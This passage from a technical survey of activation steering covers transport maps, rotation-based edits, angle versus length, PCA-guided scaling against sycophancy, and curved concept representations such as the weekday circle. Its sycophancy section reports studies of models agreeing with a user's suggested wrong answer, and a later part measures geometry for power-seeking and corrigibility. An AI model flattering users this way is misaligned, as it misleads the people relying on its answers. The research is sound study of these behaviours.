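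They fitted both methods on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives results for the models on which LinEAS did best and worst relative to Linear-AcT. Toxicity is the share of toxic responses to 2,546 prompts built to provoke them. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Edit | Toxic responses | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
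| Gemma2-2B | none | 13.4% | 14.8 | 53.0% |
| | difference in means, middle layer | 14.0% | 14.9 | 51.5% |
| | difference in means, every layer | 2.4% | 23.5 | 26.9% |
| | Linear-AcT | 7.8% | 14.8 | 52.4% |
| | LinEAS | 4.0% | 15.5 | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 18.6% | 8.5 | 48.3% |
| | difference in means, middle layer | 19.1% | 8.7 | 44.8% |
| | difference in means, every layer | 0.3% | over 1,000 | 23.1% |
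| | Linear-AcT | 11.1% | 8.7 | 47.7% |
| | LinEAS | 12.1% | 8.4 | 48.1% |

Both transport methods cut toxicity with little loss of the models' abilities. The comparison with difference in means is weak, though, because that method was tested only at a fixed strength of 1, with no search for a better one. At that strength, steering one layer had almost no effect, and steering all layers together broke the model.

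LinEAS has a clearer advantage when two edits are combined. When maps trained separately on two concepts, such as "night" and "elephant", were applied together, both concepts appeared in the same sentence 19% of the time with LinEAS, compared with 1.3% with Linear-AcT. LinEAS can also penalise the number of coordinates it edits. On Qwen-7B, it could leave about 99% of them unchanged and still remove about as much toxicity as it did without the penalty.

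Neither method accounts for correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both clouds, but a correlation of 0.9 in the source and −0.9 in the target. Linear-AcT changes nothing, because each coordinate on its own already matches the target, and the LinEAS loss at that layer is already zero. The full Gaussian map would shrink the source cloud by a factor of 4.4 along the line where the coordinates are equal and stretch it by the same factor along the line where they are opposite. A coordinate-wise map also depends on the choice of axes, and the residual stream has no preferred axes.

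### Transport between clusters

An affine map cannot split one cluster into two. If the source values form one cluster and the target values form two, around 0 and 10, an affine map that matches the means may centre the edited values near 5, where there are no target values. The Linear-AcT paper reports that individual coordinates mostly have a single peak, and does not address other cases. Even when every coordinate has a single peak, the activations can still form clusters along directions that combine several coordinates.

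*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* introduces a method, CHaRS, for concepts that take several forms, as toxicity includes both insults and threats. It works in four steps:

1. Split each cloud into k clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Compute a transport plan, which determines how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. The plan favours nearby pairs, but an added entropy term blurs it by spreading each source cluster over several targets.
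3. Give each source cluster i a displacement Dᵢ, from its centre to the weighted average of the target centres that the plan assigns to it.
4. Move a new activation h along a mixture of these displacements, h' = h + a·Σwᵢ(h)Dᵢ, where the weights wᵢ(h) sum to 1 and favour nearby clusters.

The last step is necessary because a transport plan covers only the samples used to compute it, as *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) points out. In theory, each pair of clusters would have its own Gaussian map. CHaRS assumes that all clusters have the same covariance, which reduces each map to a shift.

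Adding clusters does not necessarily change the edit much. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) proves that, for any transport plan, the average displacement of the source clusters, weighted by their sizes, equals the difference of means. Suppose 75% of the source is at 0 and 25% at 10, while 75% of the target is at 4 and 25% at 12. The means are 2.5 and 6, so their difference is 3.5. Moving the larger source cluster by 4 and the smaller by 2 gives the same weighted average.

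| Plan | Displacement from 0 | Displacement from 10 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp: each cluster goes to its nearest target | +4 | +2 | 0.75×4 + 0.25×2 = 3.5 |
| Fully blurred: both go to the target mean | +6 | −4 | 0.75×6 − 0.25×4 = 3.5 |

If an activation at 10 receives the weights 0.75 and 0.25, it moves by 3.5 to 13.5, the same as with difference in means. Under the sharp plan, it moves toward 12 only if its weights favour its own cluster. Whether the clusters affect the result therefore depends on how the weights are computed.

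### Clustered maps against a single vector

In October 2026 Makarov tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with maps fitted on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless online comments. The models continued 3,000 toxic prompts with one layer edited. Makarov compared each clustered map with difference in means at equal strength, then at matched toxicity, with the strength of difference in means set to leave the same amount of toxicity as the map. A map that only made a stronger edit would look better in the first comparison, but the second would reveal the resulting loss of fluency.

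The released CHaRS code uses four clusters of whole-text averages. With these settings, the weights stayed close to the cluster sizes. The average push differed from the difference of means by at most 2.7% of its length, and at strength 2 the two edits produced identical continuations for about half the prompts. Makarov also ran the released code on every layer, as in the CHaRS paper's toxicity experiments. In all eight tests, CHaRS was statistically equivalent to adding the difference of means at every layer, within 10% on toxicity and 2% on perplexity. The CHaRS paper reports 21% less toxicity than Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B, but that advantage did not appear in these runs.

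Makarov then built a selective map, whose push depends strongly on the token. It clusters individual tokens instead of whole texts, uses a sharp plan, and gives most of the weight to the nearest clusters. The table shows how three maps and the CHaRS defaults differ from difference in means at strength 3. Negative numbers favour the clustered map.

| Map | Gemma: toxicity at equal strength | Gemma: perplexity at matched toxicity | Granite: toxicity at equal strength | Granite: perplexity at matched toxicity |
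|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults, 4 clusters | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Nearly constant push, 32 clusters | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

The selective map with 32 clusters does better in both comparisons. To remove as much toxicity as the map, difference in means needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, and the resulting text is less fluent than the map's. The map kept its advantage in toxicity when Makarov compressed the models' weights to eight or four bits.

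Part of this gain may come from a better single vector rather than from having many vectors. The map in the last row uses the same clusters and the same plan but pushes every token in nearly the same way, and it still leaves about 30% less toxicity than difference in means. In a direct comparison at strength 3, the selective map left significantly less toxicity than the nearly constant one on Granite but not on Gemma.

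The results also call for caution because Makarov chose the settings using the same prompts as the final test, and the main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments as the maps. Two other classifiers both confirmed the advantage on Granite, but only one did so on Gemma. The experiments also don't cover jailbreaking, for which CHaRS reports its most extensive results.

A blurred plan can be worse than using no clusters. When Makarov gave the selective map the amount of blur in the CHaRS code, the steered model's output at strength 3 became repeated fragments. The small example suggests a possible reason. The blurred plan sends both source clusters, at 0 and 10, to 6, which lies between the two target clusters. Tripling those displacements sends 0 to 18 and 10 to −2.

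### Representative samples and the right inputs

Transport copies every measured difference between the two sets of activations, whether or not it is related to the concept. If the toxic samples come from online comments and the harmless ones from an encyclopaedia, the map will also move the model toward encyclopaedic prose. The map also contains no information about threats if the toxic samples are all insults.

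Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue in *Steering by Influence* that weighting all samples equally lets weak examples and unrelated concepts make the map less precise. They estimate how strongly each example of the desired concept contributes to the model's representation of it, and give the stronger examples more weight. They report better results than existing transport methods on toxicity, truthfulness and inducing chosen concepts. Reweighting helps with weak examples, but it can't add kinds of examples that are missing from the data.

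The map is also meant only for activations from the source cloud. In the Gaussian example, a value of 5 is already at the target mean, yet the map sends it to 6.5, three target standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues therefore edited an activation during text generation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. When Linear-AcT removes a concept, it edits only values within the range of its source samples. If those samples were 1, 2 and 3, it would leave a value of 4 unchanged.

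Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use the full mean-and-covariance map in *SAKE* to update facts in a model. They estimate the source distribution from paraphrases and logical implications of the old fact. They warn that mapping unrelated sentences can have unpredictable results, so they apply the map only to prompts within a set distance of the distribution's centre. A larger distance covers more paraphrases but also changes more answers to unrelated questions.

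A model can also learn when to apply the map. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a learned, input-dependent strength to the LinEAS maps. When the strength was trained only to move the source cloud, it was close to 1 for every input, so the method also penalises changes to activations that already lack the behaviour. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) derives a score from the fitted transport, which limits edits to inputs unlike the fitting data. The transport runs over the surface of a sphere, so it changes an activation's direction but not its length.

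## Rotating activations and the role of their length

Addition usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Projection also shortens it, unless it had no component along v. Rotation changes only the direction. Suppose v is the horizontal axis and h = (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Edit | Result | Length | Angle to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) | 5 | 53° |
| add 3v | (6, 4) | 7.2 | 34° |
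| project out v | (0, 4) | 4 | 90° |
| rotate to a right angle | (0, 5) | 5 | 90° |

Here, projecting an activation and rotating it to a right angle give vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Whether that difference matters depends on how later layers use length.

### What later layers do with length

Most current language models normalise activations before each attention module and MLP. The common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Activations that differ only in length, such as (0, 4) and (0, 5), therefore become identical. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, treat this as a reason to steer by changing only an activation's direction.

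But normalisation applies only to the copy that the module reads. The module adds its update to the original activation, so a longer activation is harder for later layers to turn. For example, an update of (1, 0) turns (0, 4) by 14° but (0, 5) by only 11°.

Activation length also makes addition hard to tune. In all six models that Vu and Nguyen examined, activation length grew roughly exponentially with depth, so a vector that turns an early activation a long way may hardly turn a late one. A rotation angle has the same meaning at every layer and ranges only from 0° to 360°.

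### Rotation in a fixed plane

Angular Steering chooses one plane in activation space, rotates the part of the activation that lies in this plane, and leaves the rest unchanged. Let b₁ be the concept direction v, and let b₂ be a unit vector perpendicular to it. The part of h in their plane is

p = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂

The edit replaces p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

h' = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

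If the plane is spanned by the first two coordinate axes and h = (3, 4, 7), then the projection of h onto the plane is p = (3, 4, 0), with length ‖p‖ = 5. Setting the angle to 0° gives (5, 0, 7), 90° gives (0, 5, 7), and 180° gives (−5, 0, 7). The third entry stays at 7, and the length of the whole activation stays at about 8.6.

To find b₂, Vu and Nguyen compute a difference-in-means direction at two points in every layer and take the one most similar to the others as v. They then run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, on all of these directions. They subtract from the first component its part along v, and the result is b₂. They use the plane spanned by v and b₂ throughout the model. They edit the normalised copy of the activation that each module reads, so no later normalisation would correct a change in its length.

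An adaptive version edits an activation only if v·h is positive. This spares activations that already point away from the concept.

### How rotation relates to addition and projection

Vu and Nguyen describe addition and projection as special cases of rotation. This is true if the rotation is in the plane that contains h and v, and the edited activation is rescaled to its original length. Adding a positive multiple of v then turns h towards v, subtracting one turns it away, and projection turns it to exactly 90° from v. In the example above, adding 3v and restoring the length turns (3, 4) by 19°, to (4.16, 2.77).

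Angular Steering uses a fixed plane, and most activations lie largely outside it. For the earlier example h = (3, 4, 7), projecting out v and restoring the length gives (0, 4.27, 7.47), whereas Angular Steering at 90° gives (0, 5, 7). The two results point in different directions, so Angular Steering does not reproduce projection even after normalisation.

Rotation can also leave information that projection removes. If the first coordinate measures the concept, projection sends both (3, 4) and (0, 4) to (0, 4), but rotation to a right angle with the concept's direction sends them to (0, 5) and (0, 4). Because rotation preserves length, the remaining component grows when the concept's component is deleted, so some information about the deleted component's size survives. A rotation may therefore stop a behaviour without erasing the concept.

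### Results on emotion

In Vu and Nguyen's main tests, which were on refusal, rotation matched carefully tuned addition. The fixed plane did less harm to fluency and general abilities than the plane of h and v. Vu and Nguyen also built planes for two pairs of emotions (happiness and sadness, anger and calm). They steered answers to ordinary instructions at rotation angles 10° apart and had another language model rate the emotion in the text.

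The ratings changed gradually around the circle. Happiness was low at 0°, rose until about 140°, and fell again between 290° and 310°. Anger was high up to about 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, and stayed low until about 180°. When asked how it was feeling, the model wrote "just numb" at the sad end and an exuberant reply at 230°.

This is good evidence that the rotation angle can control the strength of an emotion, but the emotion tests did not include addition, so they can't show that rotation controls it better than addition does.

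### Rotation along a great circle

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates each activation directly towards a target. All activations of a given length lie on a sphere, and the shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, like the route of a long-distance flight. The standard formula for moving along this arc is spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, which a method called COAST generalises. For an activation with unit direction u, a unit target t, and an angle φ between them, moving a fraction s of the way gives

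h' = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − s)φ)·u + sin(sφ)·t] / sin φ

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the target direction is t = (1, 0), so the angle between them is 53°. Rotating h halfway toward t gives (4.47, 2.24), which still has length 5. The midpoint of the straight line from (3, 4) to (5, 0) is (4, 2), whose length is only 4.47 because the line passes through the inside of the sphere.

The great circle lies in the plane of h and t, so each activation has its own plane of rotation. Angular Steering uses a fixed plane instead.

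A gate decides when to rotate. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method compares how well the activation matches the target and its exact opposite, and rotates only if the opposite is favoured strongly enough. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the score as the probability of matching the opposite minus the probability of matching the target. If x is the cosine between the activation and the target, this simplifies to

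gate score = −tanh(κx)

The score runs from −1, for an activation that clearly matches the target, to 1, for one that clearly matches the opposite. The constant κ sets how sharply the score changes. At κ = 20, a cosine of −0.05 gives a score of 0.76, so a slight tilt away from the target can be enough to trigger the rotation.

You, Deng and Chen report that Spherical Steering beat methods based on addition by about 10% on three multiple-choice tests. These were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event; and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. They also report that the method preserved the quality of open-ended text. A gain on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free writing, because those questions only require the model to rank answers that someone else wrote.

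It is also hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from rotation and how much from the gate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used the gated rotation to steer truthfulness but did not run a version without the gate, and it warns that its comparisons therefore mix the two effects. It found that, as with addition, the directions that steer best differ from those that probes read best, so rotation still requires choosing a good direction. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found a rotation more effective than a matched additive edit, but tested this only for safety on harmful prompts.

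### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether length should really stay fixed. They split each activation into its length r and its direction, and describe the direction by its cosine c with v:

h = r(c·v + √(1 − c²)·w)

Here w is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to v. Changing c changes the activation's angle to the concept direction, and changing r changes only its length.

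The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. Each combination of model and dataset had its own difference-in-means direction, computed from 256 pairs of texts. The edits applied to every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model.

Before any steering, linear probes were trained on the full activation, on the activation scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing scores about 50%. For example, on one sentiment dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three probes scored 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely in the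 activation's direction. This held even in Gemma, whose activations vary much more in length than those of the other models.

They then compared six edits:

| Edit | Keeps length | Gives every token the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Addition at a fixed strength | no | no |
| Addition at a fixed strength, length restored | yes | no |
| Addition with the strength matched to each token | no | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | yes | no |
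| Rotation to a target cosine | yes | yes |
| Rotation to a target cosine, length multiplied by a chosen factor | no | yes |

For the edits that do not fix the cosine of each token, they adjusted the strength until the average cosine matched the target.

Matched addition isolates the effect of length most clearly. To reach a target cosine γ, it adds a·v with

a = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

If v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), their cosine is 0.6. Adding 2.33v to h raises the cosine to 0.8 and gives (5.33, 4), which has length 6.67. Rotating h to the same cosine gives (4, 3), which keeps the original length of 5. Both results point in the same direction, but rotation shrinks the component perpendicular to v from 4 to 3. Strengthening one concept at fixed length necessarily weakens everything else in the activation.

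At low target cosines, the two edits performed about equally well. At high target cosines, rotation raised perplexity much more and reduced MMLU accuracy more, while the two edits had similar effects on the target behaviour on average. Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the length directly by rotating to a target cosine and multiplying the result by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average gain on the target behaviour in percentage points.

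| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Gain, original length | Gain, 1.2 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, a length factor of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal value, so the model was badly damaged. A target cosine of 0.3 achieves most of the available gain with far less damage, and there the length makes almost no difference. These results are evidence against treating exact length preservation as a rule, but choosing a moderate angle matters much more than choosing the length.

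Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more capacity for content other than the steered concept. Another possible explanation is normalisation, which means the next module receives the same direction whatever the activation's length and so computes the same update. If the strong edit has made this update unreliable, a longer activation limits the harm. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

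Restoring the length after ordinary addition made little difference to the results. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves length, but at high strengths it raised perplexity far more than addition with the length restored. Addition turns a long activation less than a short one pointing the same way, while a fixed rotation turns both equally. For example, adding 3v turns (3, 4) by 19° but turns (30, 40), which is ten times as long, by less than 3°. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt often has an exceptionally long activation. Addition hardly turns it, which may partly explain why addition does less damage.

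One result supports the great-circle path. Aparin and Gaintseva took activations already rotated to the target and turned the perpendicular part w by 0.2 radians (about 11°), keeping the cosine and length fixed. This raised perplexity by a further 22–23%. The great circle avoids this increase because it doesn't change the direction of w.

The study covers only one layer per model and one way of estimating directions. It also provides no rule for choosing a length factor in advance.

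### Sycophancy

Rotation did poorly in a test on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is correct. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a biased answer. The honesty rate is the share of responses that chose the unbiased option.

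The paper that introduced PCA-guided Activation Scaling (PAS) compared Angular Steering with PAS and several other methods. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, it recorded the largest rise and the largest fall in honesty at any setting. The table gives the averages in percentage points. The rank correlation measures how consistently honesty rises as the setting increases, where 1 means it rises at every step.

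| Method | Largest rise in honesty | Largest fall in honesty | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | 2.2 | 11.8 | −0.29 |
| Addition of the difference in means | 8.2 | 15.5 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| PAS | 13.5 | 18.0 | 0.92 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the fixed target angle, which discards differences between inputs. With a target of 90°, for instance, (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both become (0, 5), although they started on opposite sides of the target direction. The paper argues that a fixed angle suits a behaviour that is either on or off, such as refusal, but not one that varies by degree. Rotating every activation by the same amount, instead of to the same angle, would keep the differences between inputs and could test the explanation.

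The range of angles may also have hidden part of the effect. Chen and colleagues tested angles from −90° to 150°, but not 180°, the direction opposite to v. On one dataset, Gemma's honesty was 39.0% without steering. It was 4.9% at 30° and rose steadily to 34.1% at 150°. Honesty was lowest near v, as one would expect if v points towards sycophancy, so the most honest angles may lie in the untested range. This can't explain everything, because the angle barely affected Llama or Qwen on the same dataset. But Chen and colleagues also edited only one layer, whereas Vu and Nguyen steer at every layer.

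Rank correlation is a poor measure for rotation, because an effect that rises and falls smoothly around a circle can have a correlation near zero with the angle even when the angle controls it well.

### Scaling a subspace instead

PAS neither rotates activations to a fixed angle nor preserves their length. It starts from 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts, takes the difference in activation within each pair, and uses PCA to find the 100 or 150 directions along which these differences vary most. At run time it splits each activation, after subtracting the average difference μ, into a part z within those directions and a remainder q. It then scales them separately:

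h' = μ + β²z + βq

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. In the tests, larger values generally made the models more honest and smaller values made them more sycophantic.

Suppose μ is zero, z is the horizontal part, and β = 1.5. Then (3, 4) becomes (6.75, 6) and (−3, 4) becomes (−6.75, 6). The two inputs remain distinct, whereas rotating both to a fixed angle would make them identical. PAS amplifies whatever each activation already contains in those directions rather than pushing activations towards honesty, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to know why this makes the models more honest.

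The trend mostly held for open-ended questions. For example, Qwen's honesty rate on stories narrated by someone in the wrong rose from 57.9% to 87.0%, though each of these tests used only 30 examples.

Length seems to matter here too. Chen and colleagues also tried the exponents 1.5 and 0.5 in place of 2 and 1. Both versions multiply z by β relative to q, so apart from the small role of μ, the resulting activations differ only in length. The exponents 1.5 and 0.5 give shorter activations when β is above 1. With them, the average largest rise in honesty fell from 13.5 to 7.3 points and the rank correlation from 0.92 to 0.48.

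## Evidence that concepts lie on curves and surfaces

The edits described so far don't use the order of a concept's values, such as days of the week or temperatures. But an edit that changes Tuesday to Friday depends on where those values lie in the model's representation space, and for some concepts they lie along a curve.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the best-known examples using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The search had three steps:

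1. Group features whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild activations from one group alone, leaving out every other feature.
3. Plot the results with PCA and look for shapes.

In GPT-2 Small, the representations of the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The same was true of the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

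Two unrelated one-dimensional concepts can together fill a plane, so a concept that fills a plane is not necessarily two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like dog breeds. A circle's coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. On numerical versions of both tests, the weekday group looked less reducible than typical groups. Engels and colleagues also report interventions indicating that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

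### The arc and the chord

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighboring days are 51.4° apart. Tuesday to Friday is three steps, or 154.3°, so the arc between them has length 2.69. The chord, the straight line between them, has length 2 × sin(77.1°) = 1.95. The arc is therefore 1.38 times as long as the chord.

The midpoint of the chord is only cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre. The table gives each day's distance from this point and from the midpoint of the arc.

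| Point | Wed, Thu | Tue, Fri | Mon, Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the chord | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Middle of the arc | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

An activation halfway along the arc is clearly close to Wednesday and Thursday, but one halfway along the chord is almost equally far from every day. Later layers may therefore have little basis for distinguishing one day from another.

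The arc and the chord differ less over short distances. Between neighbouring days, the arc is only 1.03 times as long as the chord, and the midpoint of the chord is at 0.90 of the radius. Between opposite points, the arc is π/2 (about 1.57) times as long as the chord, which is the maximum for a circle.

### How text can produce a circle

A model's representations can form a circle even if no calculation requires one. Suppose a model represents each day of the week as a vector of length 1, and days close together in the week have similar vectors because they appear in similar texts. If the dot product is 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart, PCA places the seven days evenly around a circle in calendar order, and the plane of that circle holds 75% of the variance. The circle results from symmetry, since moving every day forward by one leaves all the dot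 products unchanged.

Concepts on an open scale, such as age, can also lie on a curve. If very different ages are all about equally dissimilar, their vectors stop getting farther apart as the age gap grows. This can't happen along a straight line, so the vectors must follow a curve.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Prieto and colleagues (2026) as evidence that regularities in data can produce such curves and surfaces. It also cites a formal theory by Modell and colleagues (2025) that relates the geometry of activations to the structure of the underlying concept.

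### Seven points or a continuous circle

*Spokes, not a Ring*, published in October 2026, examines whether the parts of the weekday circle between the days mean anything. Researchers usually obtain the circle by averaging the activations for each day and fitting a smooth curve through the seven averages. This produces a continuous curve even if the model uses only seven points.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages for neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, so the days lie roughly evenly around a circle. Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between them.

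Positions between days on the circle may represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases for early and late times move an activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with prompts that named a clock time and a day, but the shift was at most 6.3°, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. They also found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle, and that moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

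Uncertainty was another candidate for what the space between two days encodes, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Activations stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved 21–27% closer to the centre, whereas an even split should have put them between the days if that space encoded uncertainty.

They also examined nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. To find out why, they replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, which means context mostly shifts all seven days together and rarely turns one day towards another.

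Finally, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly a small change to the activation at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and higher between them. Regions of low sensitivity extended outward from each day like spokes. Earlier work has linked low sensitivity to regions that ordinary activations occupy, but they say this link needs more study.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the weekday circle is not a continuous scale. However, weekdays are seven separate words, so the result may not apply to quantities with intermediate values, which the study did not test.

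### Quantities that vary continuously

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-1B represents the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. They prompted the model with long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The activations formed a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

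Probes gave evidence of curvature without relying on a plot. A probe that could distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 did worse on pairs farther along the scale. If the representations lay on a straight line, the direction that separates one pair of neighbours would also separate the others. A single probe with a separate output for each of the nine means was 87–99% accurate, depending on the layer.

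Studies of positions and counts have given similar results. According to Engels and colleagues, Yedidia (2023) showed that GPT-2's token position vectors form a helix. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied the geometry of a counting task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, cite that work as evidence that open-ended numerical concepts have the topology of a line rather than a loop.

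Bhalla and colleagues themselves surveyed nine concepts at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Concept | Shape | Source of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | paraboloid (a bowl-shaped surface) | prompts giving a colour code |
| Places | branching tree | prompts giving coordinates |
| Weekdays | circle | prompts giving a time and a day |
| Years | helix | prompts giving a date |
| Temperature | line | prompts giving degrees Fahrenheit |
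| Age | line | prompts giving an age |
| Formality | line | an existing dataset |
| Sentence length | line | Wikipedia text |
| Political bias | one-dimensional scale | partly model-written text |

They tested whether such shapes affect the output by patching, which means changing an activation during a run. For temperature, they divided the scale into 5 to 10 bands, averaged the activations in each band, and placed further points on straight lines between neighbouring averages. They then took a prompt from the middle of the range that ended in "which is", so the model had to describe the temperature. They shifted the prompt's activation by the difference between each point and the overall mean.

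As the edit moved along the scale, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues report the same smoothness for naming colours. These results show that the model uses information in these subspaces, but not that the path has to be curved, because the test did not include a straight path between the ends of the scale for comparison.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

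A sparse autoencoder builds activations from straight directions, so it is not obvious how it would represent a curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the flat subspace that contains the curve. For the weekday circle, the same few features would be active on every day, in different amounts.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers one stretch of the curve, such as a single day, with almost no overlap.
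- **Dilution:** many overlapping features are active for each value, and no small group is enough.

The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the layer-19 activations and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added features one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variance. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the usual outcome was dilution, in which the shape is spread across many features. For the years, some features were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade.

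The shape is therefore still present, but it is split into pieces that are hard to interpret individually. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with a single feature often fails, because the feature matches only a short stretch of the curve and adding more of it pushes the activation off the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed the shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the known concepts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard their method as an unreliable workaround.

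### The distortion ratio

Power-seeking has no natural cycle like the days of the week, so researchers need another way to detect curvature. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) use the distortion ratio in *Curveball Steering*. This is the geodesic distance between two points divided by the straight-line distance. It is 1 in a flat space and 1.38 for Tuesday and Friday on the ideal circle.

They measured it for self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Each concept had between about 2,000 and 3,300 multiple-choice questions written by a language model. The geodesics took several steps to estimate:

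1. Train several variational autoencoders on the activations. Each one compresses an activation into a short code z and decodes it again, and its training pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve.
2. Compute each decoder's Jacobian J, a matrix that records how the decoded activation moves when the code changes slightly. A small step dz in the code then has length √(dzᵀJᵀJ dz), which is how far the activation moves.
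3. Average JᵀJ over the decoders to get a single metric.
4. Join the codes of two activations by a chain of points and adjust the points by gradient descent to find an approximately shortest path. Its length is the geodesic distance.
5. Divide by the straight distance between the two codes.

Raval and colleagues used 500 random pairs per concept and found many ratios well above 1, with distributions that differed between concepts. They plot these distributions without giving averages, and do not say whether the activations came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, the two models in their steering experiments.

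They conclude that activation space is not flat, but the ratio can't establish this because its two distances are in different units. The geodesic distance measures how far the activation moves, while the straight distance measures how far the code moves. A decoder that multiplies every code by 3 is flat, yet every pair of codes would have a ratio of 3. If it stretched one axis by 3 and left another unchanged, ratios would range from 1 to 3 without any curvature. Dividing the geodesic distance by the straight distance between the two decoded activations would remove this problem.

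The ratio rose with curvature, as it should, when Raval and colleagues tested it on artificial data placed on spheres of different sizes. But even a sound measurement would describe the whole cloud of activations, and the curvature could come from differences in topic or wording between the questions rather than from power-seeking.

### Why one vector works on some inputs and not others

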